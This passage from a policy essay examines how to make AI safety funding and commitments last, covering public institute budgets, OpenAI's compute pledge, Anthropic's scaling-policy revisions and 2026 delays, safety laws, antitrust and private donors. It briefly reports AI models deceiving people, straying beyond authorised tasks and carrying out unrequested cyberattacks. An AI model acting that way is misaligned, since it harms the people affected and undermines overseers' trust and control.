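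The levy raises just enough to pay for a core team of 40 people and the secure sites. Collection starts a year before the institute opens, which creates a reserve of £15 million. Each year the tax authority adjusts the rate to raise the target amount, as the FDA does. If the reserve grows beyond £15 million, the levy falls, so the institute can't accumulate money as the Nuclear Waste Fund did. The FDA's fees stop if Congress cuts its own contribution too far. A similar rule would be dangerous here because a budget cut would also take away the core team's money.

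A statute sets out the institute's duties and gives its director a six-year term. If the post is empty, the deputy takes over automatically. The institute publishes the main results of each test within 90 days unless a named security official objects in writing, and it publishes the number of objections. The auditor reviews the institute in the sixth year. If lawmakers have not renewed the institute by the end of the eighth year, it shrinks to the core team for two years.

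After a change of government, a new minister who dislikes the institute can't close it or tell it to stop publishing without breaking the law. If the new government provides no more money but doesn't change existing law, the institute has two full years before it must shrink to 40 people. If the government also persuades the legislature to cancel the advance money, the institute must shrink as soon as it can end its contracts. Repealing the levy would leave it with enough money to pay the core team for one year.

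So the design can withstand an unfriendly minister but not a determined majority in the legislature, and in a democracy that is probably as much protection as it should have. It is weakest when the director's term ends, because the government could then appoint someone who does as little as the law allows, and no funding rule can prevent that. If a panel of outside scientists drew up a shortlist, such an appointment would be more embarrassing but still possible.

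Suppose attention fades, and each year for three years the legislature provides 20% less new money than the year before. Attention returns at the start of the fourth year. The table shows the institute's total income, including the levy, in millions of inflation-adjusted pounds.

| Year | Ordinary yearly budgets | Money two years ahead | Money two years ahead, topped up from year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
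| 1 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 37.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 32.9 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 37.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 50.0 |

Without a top-up, the institute loses £36.7 million under either advance funding or yearly budgets. But with advance funding, the worst year comes after lawmakers' interest has returned, so they still have time to reverse the cuts they made for the fourth and fifth years. If they do, only £7 million is missing, and the reserve can cover that. With yearly budgets, the cuts have already harmed the institute by the time lawmakers change their minds.

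If the lull lasted much longer, the institute would have to shrink. It should cut rented computing and outside work first, though 100 testers could not work effectively for long without enough computing. If its income fell below about £30 million, it would also have to cut staff.

**A budget freeze** that lasts two years while costs rise by 3% a year would reduce the value of the legislature's £35 million by about £2 million, the equivalent of eight staff. A freeze does more harm while the institute is still growing. In the United States, for example, a stopgap law normally holds an agency to the previous year's rate of spending and bars it from starting new work. An institute with 50 people could be unable to hire the next 25 for a whole year. Money provided two years ahead would already include the planned increase, so the institute could keep hiring, and the levy would keep the core team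 working during a shutdown.

A freeze by ministerial order is harder to resist. If officials ban hiring or withhold money the legislature has provided, the institute may have to go to court. Even if it wins, it could lose staff, because people will look for other jobs while the case goes on. The law should therefore exempt the institute from general hiring freezes and require the finance ministry to release the institute's money automatically at the start of each year.

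Few governments will accept the whole design, so the parts each adopts first should depend on what has gone wrong in that country. The American centre's recent setbacks came more from officials' decisions than from budget cuts, so a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish would help it more than a larger funding authorisation. Britain's institute already has a planned budget for several years, and would benefit most from annual increases that keep pace with the cost of employing the staff it needs.

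## Making AI companies' safety commitments last

A public institute can test frontier models, but the companies that build them do much of the work of making them safe. Company executives can usually cut that work without asking a legislature or telling the public. Several companies have made promises that were supposed to limit this freedom.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other work.

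*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that amount. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. But Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because "secured to date" meant that it covered only computing power OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, and the company's total was growing fast. The table assumes that the total triples every year and that the team keeps a fifth of the original amount.

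| Years after the pledge | Company's compute | Team's compute | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 20 | 0.25% |

If the total only doubled each year, the share would still fall to 1.25%. A fixed amount of compute retains some use, but experiments on frontier models need more compute as the models grow.

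The timing was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. In the table's units, the team would get 80 over four years on the first reading and 20 on the second, which is 2% or 0.5% of the company's total of 4,000 (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700). On the third reading, OpenAI could have denied breaking its promise until 2027, three years after it disbanded the team.

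OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, so a four-year compute promise would go through sixteen reviews. If each review carried a 5% chance of a serious cut, the chance of avoiding one for all four years would be 44%. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews.

According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. He stopped working at OpenAI after November 2023, when he and other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff rebellion brought Altman back. Five sources said the compute shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start.

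After the team's leaders resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasise testing models under development over theories about future ones. A change of method can be a good reason to close a research team, but it is a less convincing explanation for a shortage that began months before they described the change.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

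Anthropic promised safeguards instead of resources. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

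The rules did affect the company's behavior. In May 2025 evaluators found that a new Claude model might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic then activated its stricter safeguards for the first time, including classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards.

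Anthropic's promise to pause was never absolute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause that Anthropic had put in a footnote. At first the clause let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe.

The second version, published in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single careless rival could have released Anthropic from its promise.

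On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer implied that the company would pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding list it recommends for the whole industry. It has not committed to following those recommendations if its rivals do not.

Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because competitors might not match it. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is time inconsistency complicated by competition, since the best choice when the time comes depends on what rivals do. Anthropic was acting on a problem it expected to face later, as it conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that "this situation has not yet arisen".

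Anthropic also had trouble measuring how dangerous its models were. Because crossing a threshold could lead to an expensive pause, the company had a motive to conclude that its models had not crossed it. The evidence was also often ambiguous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

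Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had thought a pause was unlikely anyway, and they preferred an honest revision to a promise Anthropic would abandon once it became hard to keep. They also welcomed two additions, a public Roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. But they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

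Their argument for honesty is good, but it does little to restore trust. If a company drops a promise it no longer expects to keep, staff and outsiders have less reason to rely on its next one.

The revision also changed the default when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors fell short. Now it plans weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Companies reveal little about their security, so the default will often determine which safeguards Anthropic uses.

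Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December, was the ninth version in less than three years, an average of about one every four months. Some changes fixed faults, but a team planning a five-year project can't rely on a document that changes so often.

One useful change is that, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress is met if the company observes "or expects" the doubling. (It is also met if AI models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.) Forecasts matter because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them.

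In a stock market filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In a filing eight days earlier, it had said only that it might do so soon.

This episode gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold doesn't require a pause. At that point the company plans to log all critical AI development, start ambitious security projects and publish Risk Reports that outsiders review, among other steps. With less to lose, Anthropic declared the threshold met before any released model had clearly reached it. Nobody can know what it would have decided under the old policy, when a similar finding could have required much stronger security first.

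### The delays of autumn 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading companies to slow down together but did not pause on its own, according to The Next Web. In his September essay, Amodei went further and committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees, check that the company follows its safety practices, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan (2026) described the commitment as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The first evaluators had begun work by the end of November.

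On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy. No incident prompted the delay. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were following.

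Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer.

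The pretraining delay attracted the most attention but may have the smallest effect. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days is probably slightly too low, as Lifland acknowledges. By the same modelling, however, the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, provided Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration.

The estimate for the pretraining delay is so low mainly because smaller-scale research continues. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Amodei was referring to the company's schedule and Lifland to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, so both could be right. Either way, the delay would be valuable mainly for what the transferred staff achieve during it.

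Outsiders can't easily verify the delay. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the start and stop dates of large training runs.

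Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in cryptography were also circulating, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. It is still some evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any slowdown.

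In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

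OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It had withheld the earlier model, though it was finished, because the model failed tests against a standard. That is stronger evidence of a working safeguard than a delay with no stated test, but OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and could have overruled the result.

### Is this a stop-go cycle?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and nine months later it delayed pretraining. If the company's caution simply follows public alarm, the same staff and rules will be vulnerable when alarm fades. If instead the company is learning, later changes should follow new evidence about AI.

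An observer could not tell from the autumn delays alone whether evidence of danger or public alarm had mattered more, because both rose together. AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks.

The Superalignment team is the clearest case of a stop. OpenAI announced no finding that superhuman AI had become easier to control, and Kahn's sources say the team lost out in quarterly competition for chips. The changes to Anthropic's policy look more like learning, since the company found real problems with its thresholds and kept the safeguards it already had. But the changes also served its commercial interests, so outsiders should ask for better evidence than they would if the changes had cost it money.

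The staff transfers are a good test of whether the commitment lasts, because moving people between teams is easier than hiring and just as easy to reverse. Anthropic could publish the number of technical staff working on alignment and security now, then publish it again in November 2027. If the number falls, the company should name the finding or finished project that justified it. It should also explain in January what improved enough for pretraining to start, because Amodei has said only that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied.

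### What makes a company's promise hold

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments they had made in 2023 and found uneven compliance. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero.

The study gave credit only for what companies had disclosed, so some may have lost points for good security that they kept secret. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, although it had made its Superalignment pledge in the same month as its White House commitments. A company can evidently score well overall and still fail to keep an expensive promise.

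The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, graded companies' safety practices more broadly in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Companies and legislators have several ways to make such promises harder to abandon.

| Device | Example | How a company can escape |
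|---|---|---|
| Input pledge | OpenAI's 20% of compute | Choose a favourable base, or keep postponing delivery |
| If-then rule | Anthropic's capability thresholds | Rewrite the rule, or decide that the evidence is unclear |
| Outside audit | METR's review of Anthropic | Redact the findings, or withdraw access |
| Board or trust approval | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace the people who must approve |
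| Matching clause | Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards | Doubt the evidence about rivals |
| Framework law | California's SB 53 | Publish a less demanding framework |

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. Such a pledge suits long-lead work because people can count staff and chips every quarter, while the safety they produce may take years to appear. The wording has to deal with growth, delay and secrecy. For example, a company could promise its safety teams the following:

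- In each quarter they may use at least 10% of the compute that the company used in the previous quarter for research and training, and never less than they had a year earlier.
- The company adds any shortfall to the next quarter's allocation.
- An outside auditor publishes the percentage and the definition of safety work behind it.

If total compute triples every year, the teams would have 810 units after four years, about forty times the 20 in OpenAI's version, even though the percentage is half as large. A small team might not be able to use that much, so it should be free to decline some of it. The pledge doesn't ensure that the work is good, and it would be wasteful if the most useful research needed people more than chips.

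A dated goal is a useful addition because it measures output. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success but had described the comparison in advance, which makes the claim easier to check. However, the company doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments and can change them.

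Outside audits make a company's other promises more believable. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed about how close the company was to its research threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. Five days after METR published its view, Anthropic declared the threshold met, although its earlier filing suggests that it was already moving toward that conclusion.

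Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a model is highly capable and the company has heavily redacted its report. An auditor who depends on the company's invitation may also hesitate to offend it. A contract for several years, with public notice required if the company ends it early, would make it harder to withdraw access quietly.

Requiring board approval gives more people the power to refuse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, helps choose its directors. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk that rivals already create, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes the company's warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. That would protect careless directors as much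 as those who favour caution.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the decision last. Directors have a better chance of enforcing a specific rule, such as a ban on releasing a model that fails a named test, than of winning a general argument about the company's direction. Staff and investors would know the rule in advance, and the board could apply it without dismissing anyone.

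A matching clause addresses the fear of falling behind. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 6 and reduces a shared danger, a benefit worth 4 to that company and 4 to its only rival. A company that adopts it alone loses 2, but if both adopt it, each gains 2. Neither will adopt it first unless it expects the other to follow.

If the rival has promised to match any safeguard it can verify, and has a chance v of verifying this one, the first company's expected gain from going first is −2 + 4v, so it should do so only if v is above 50%. Outside audits can make a matching clause work by raising v. The promise also has to be binding, because once the first company has acted, the rival gains 4 by doing nothing and only 2 by matching. If both companies promise only to match, neither is obliged to go first.

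Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund want other companies to make the same promise. The promise is modest because the most important safeguards may be expensive, and companies would often adopt cheap improvements without it.

### Laws that enforce companies' own frameworks

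Several governments now require companies to publish frameworks like Anthropic's. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may revise it, but must publish any significant change within 30 days and give their reasons. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

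New York's RAISE Act, which state leaders amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet the underlying duties in the AI Act, including assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, California's maximum penalty is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, so publicity and the risk of a court case probably matter more there.

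These laws penalize companies for secretly breaking their promises but leave them free to write weaker ones. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, as long as it published and explained the change. The penalties also give companies a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

Anthropic already keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. These laws may therefore not cover a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. Legislators could close part of this gap by setting a minimum standard and making companies wait, perhaps 90 days, before a weaker framework takes effect.

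Congress might override the state laws. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing.

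*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal rules for risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving AI, and the pace of development. Under the proposal, the government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. This goes much further than holding companies to their own frameworks and would answer Anthropic's main objection to acting alone, at least within the United States. Williams and Freund argued in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation, and the essay is a considerable step in that direction.

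He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with AI law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability gives a company a reason to keep safety work going when regulators lose interest, although a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm.

### The antitrust obstacle

If each company would slow down only when the others did, they could agree to slow down together. American antitrust law makes this risky because it bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to release fewer or weaker products could count as such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

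Six days after that essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim looks hard to prove if public statements are the main evidence, because companies can reach the same view separately. The delays of 2026 also happened at different times and for different stated reasons. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because lawyers may advise executives not to discuss the pace of development at all.

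Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They had some reason for caution, because companies could use a safety exemption to protect their profits or keep out new competitors.

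Much of what companies need to do together is less legally risky than agreeing on a pace. They can share test methods and information about dangerous failures, and each can announce its own safeguards without asking what the others will do. A promise to match a rival's security is easier to defend than a promise to delay products when a rival does, because customers benefit from better security and usually lose from delay.

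In an actual slowdown, companies would face much less legal risk by following a government rule than by making a private agreement. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan, but customers could still sue. Only legislation could reliably remove that risk, and it would also let Congress decide how long the slowdown lasts and who checks that companies comply.

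## Making private grants last

Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies and governments. They don't face elections or annual appropriations, so they could make steadier commitments than governments. But a private donor can withdraw without anyone's approval, and most of the money comes from a few people who made their fortunes in technology.

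### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly recommends grants for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

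Other funders are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025 but may give around $250 million in 2026. The main private funders' published totals and plans suggest that Coefficient supplied about 70% of their combined funding in 2025 and will supply about 55% in 2026. These shares are rough, because funders may not carry out their plans and some money passes through two of them.

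A newsletter article, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, estimates Coefficient's share at 30% to 40% of tracked funding from all sources since 2017. That is probably too low, because the article credits Coefficient with $336 million over the whole period, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone.

Coefficient Giving has long wanted other funders to join it. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that other donors could correct Coefficient's blind spots, and admitted that Coefficient had been slow to expand its funding of technical research. According to its chief executive, donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed across all causes in 2024 (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). In 2025 they supplied over $200 million of more than $1 billion, or roughly a fifth (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

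Researchers in one area can face a sharp funding cut even while their field as a whole is growing, as happened in 2024. That year Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas, together less than 5% of its annual grants, while planning to give more overall. One was research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The foundation said that its leaders had too much to oversee, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work.

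Accounts can also suggest a funding collapse that didn't happen. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI models that may work against their users, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. American accounting rules usually record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so a year of high revenue can be followed by several with almost none. That may explain Redwood's drop, though the cause is not public. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years at that rate. Spending and staff numbers are a better guide than revenue to whether a group has suffered a cut.

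Redwood's growth since then may be riskier than its lean year. Coefficient's staff have recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Per year, that is about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. If Coefficient did not renew this funding, few other donors could replace it, and Redwood would have to lay off most of the people it is now hiring.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

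In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Howcroft 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*).

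FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The fund's collapse had nothing to do with how risky AI seemed. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the public far more interested in AI. The collapse is therefore a useful natural test of what happens when a donor disappears for reasons unrelated to the danger or to the quality of the work.

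People whose grants had not yet arrived were in trouble immediately. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, and left on 1 February, less than three months after the bankruptcy.

People who had already received their money could still lose it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover its past payments. Howcroft reported that payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing were particularly at risk, and that FTX had two years to make its claims. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several organisations in the effective altruism movement, paid back $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX in 2022. By 2024 the bankruptcy estate had collected about $70 million from more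 than 50 non-profits working on many causes, without suing any of them.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) soon invited stranded grantees to apply for funding. It did not guarantee grants, but it promised to give weight to stability and aimed to answer most non-urgent applications within six weeks. It later recorded $753,162 in grants to help affected individuals change careers. It listed its grants to organisations separately, so the total support it gave is unclear.

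Open Philanthropy itself paused most new commitments on long-term risks, including AI, in November 2022. It lifted the pause about a month and a half later but set a higher standard for grants. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, estimated that only about 55% of the money it had granted in the previous eighteen months would have met the new standard. He attributed the higher standard to the loss of FTX's money, growing demand for grants and the fall of almost two-thirds in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2022. He still expected Open Philanthropy's total spending on these risks to stay level or rise.

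A similar loss would probably do more damage today than the Future Fund's collapse did. The fund had existed for only nine months, which was too short for many organisations to come to depend on it. If Coefficient halved its AI giving from the 2026 level, the other private funders would have to increase theirs by nearly two-thirds to fill the gap. The long-term damage from the collapse is unknown because nobody seems to have compared the Future Fund's grantees with similar researchers over time, as Tham and colleagues did for NIH labs.

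### Counting the fortunes behind the donors

Having several donors helps protect a group from losing its funding, but less so when those donors share a source of money. The Future Fund gave Longview $15 million to grant to others (Fortune, 2022), so a group funded by both was less protected than one with two independent donors.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies how AI systems fail, has a broader base than most. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters for the commitments it won in 2025:

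- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University
- The AI Safety Fund, which pools money from companies and foundations

The AI Safety Fund's own donors include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Coefficient has supported the Georgetown centre. So FAR.AI's five supporters depend heavily on three private fortunes and four companies, all in technology. FAR.AI has not published how much each supporter gave. If one of them gave 80%, losing it would still put FAR.AI in serious trouble.

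Shared risk can make a group much more likely to lose all its donors at once. Suppose a group has four equal donors, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If the withdrawals are independent, the chance of losing all four in the same year is one in 10,000. If half of that 10% instead comes from the risk of a stock market crash that would make all four withdraw, the chance rises to about one in twenty, even though each donor's chance of withdrawing is still 10%.

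New money from AI companies could make this worse. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated that the combined pledge could reach $37.8 billion, based on the company's latest disclosed valuation at the time. Coefficient expects a wave of new donors but doesn't know when it will come or how large it will be. Shares in AI companies would probably fall in the same downturn as shares in Meta and Google, since Meta and Google are investing heavily in AI. Cryptocurrency and Meta shares fell together in 2022 even though the businesses had little in common.

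A good argument for holding AI shares is that they gain value when AI advances quickly, which is when safety research is most needed, and lose value if the technology disappoints. Some investors call this mission hedging. But share prices track expected profits, which can fall while the danger grows. Internet companies' shares crashed in 2000, yet the internet kept spreading. A serious AI accident could also wipe out much of the donors' wealth just when researchers needed more money. Donors can reduce this risk by selling enough shares to cover a grant when they promise it and keeping the proceeds in something safer.

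Donors who own AI shares also have a financial interest in what their grantees find. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI has ranked Anthropic first but has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, so there is no obvious favouritism. Still, a group that tests AI companies should want some donors who own no shares in them.

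### Writing a grant that lasts

A multi-year grant reduces how often a group has to raise money. Coefficient's staff have recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If Coefficient follows through, Epoch can offer three-year contracts without worrying that donors' priorities will change next year. But a promise to pay later is worth little if the donor goes bankrupt, as the Future Fund's grantees found. Paying the full amount at the start is safer for the recipient, although it gives the donor less control.

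Donors that leave should give notice and reduce their payments gradually. The Center for Effective Philanthropy points out that funders' power and distance can shield them from some of the harm a bad exit does. An exit grant could pay full support for one year and half for the next. If a funder ended a tenth of its grants each year on those terms, the exits would cost it an extra 15% of its normal grant budget. That is expensive, but much of the money would pay for finishing the work and handing it over, and staff would have less reason to leave at the first rumour of an exit.

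Groups also need operating reserves, but donors often discourage them by giving less to groups that have them. A funder can state in the grant agreement that it won't count, say, twelve months of reserves against a renewal. The reserve should come from more than one donor, because if it all comes from one, the same legal claims may apply to all of it.

Reserves at many small groups tie up a lot of money, so funders could share an emergency fund instead. American science foundations have done something similar on their own. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) reports that the Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdocs, while the much smaller Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or come late. Harvey Fineberg, Moore's retired president, said that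 philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs". An emergency fund of $20 million would be only about 1% of private AI safety giving in 2026. It could keep ten groups with annual budgets of $2 million going for a year, but it would not replace Coefficient's funding.

A pooled fund collects money from several donors and gives grantees one place to apply. It can continue if one donor leaves, but it also depends on a manager that can close. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then took over. The grants continued, but the companies' own association now manages money for independent research on their products. Donors to a pooled fund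 should agree in advance who takes over if the manager closes.

An endowment removes the need for renewals but is expensive. At a 5% return after inflation, a group that spends $5 million a year needs about $100 million to last forever, $62 million to last twenty years and $22 million to last five. If AI is likely to transform the world within a few years, the extra $78 million for a permanent endowment would do more good funding three similar groups for five years each. Endowments make most sense for a body that has to be independent of every donor, such as an auditor of AI companies. Such a body should not invest its endowment in AI shares.

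### What long grants do for research

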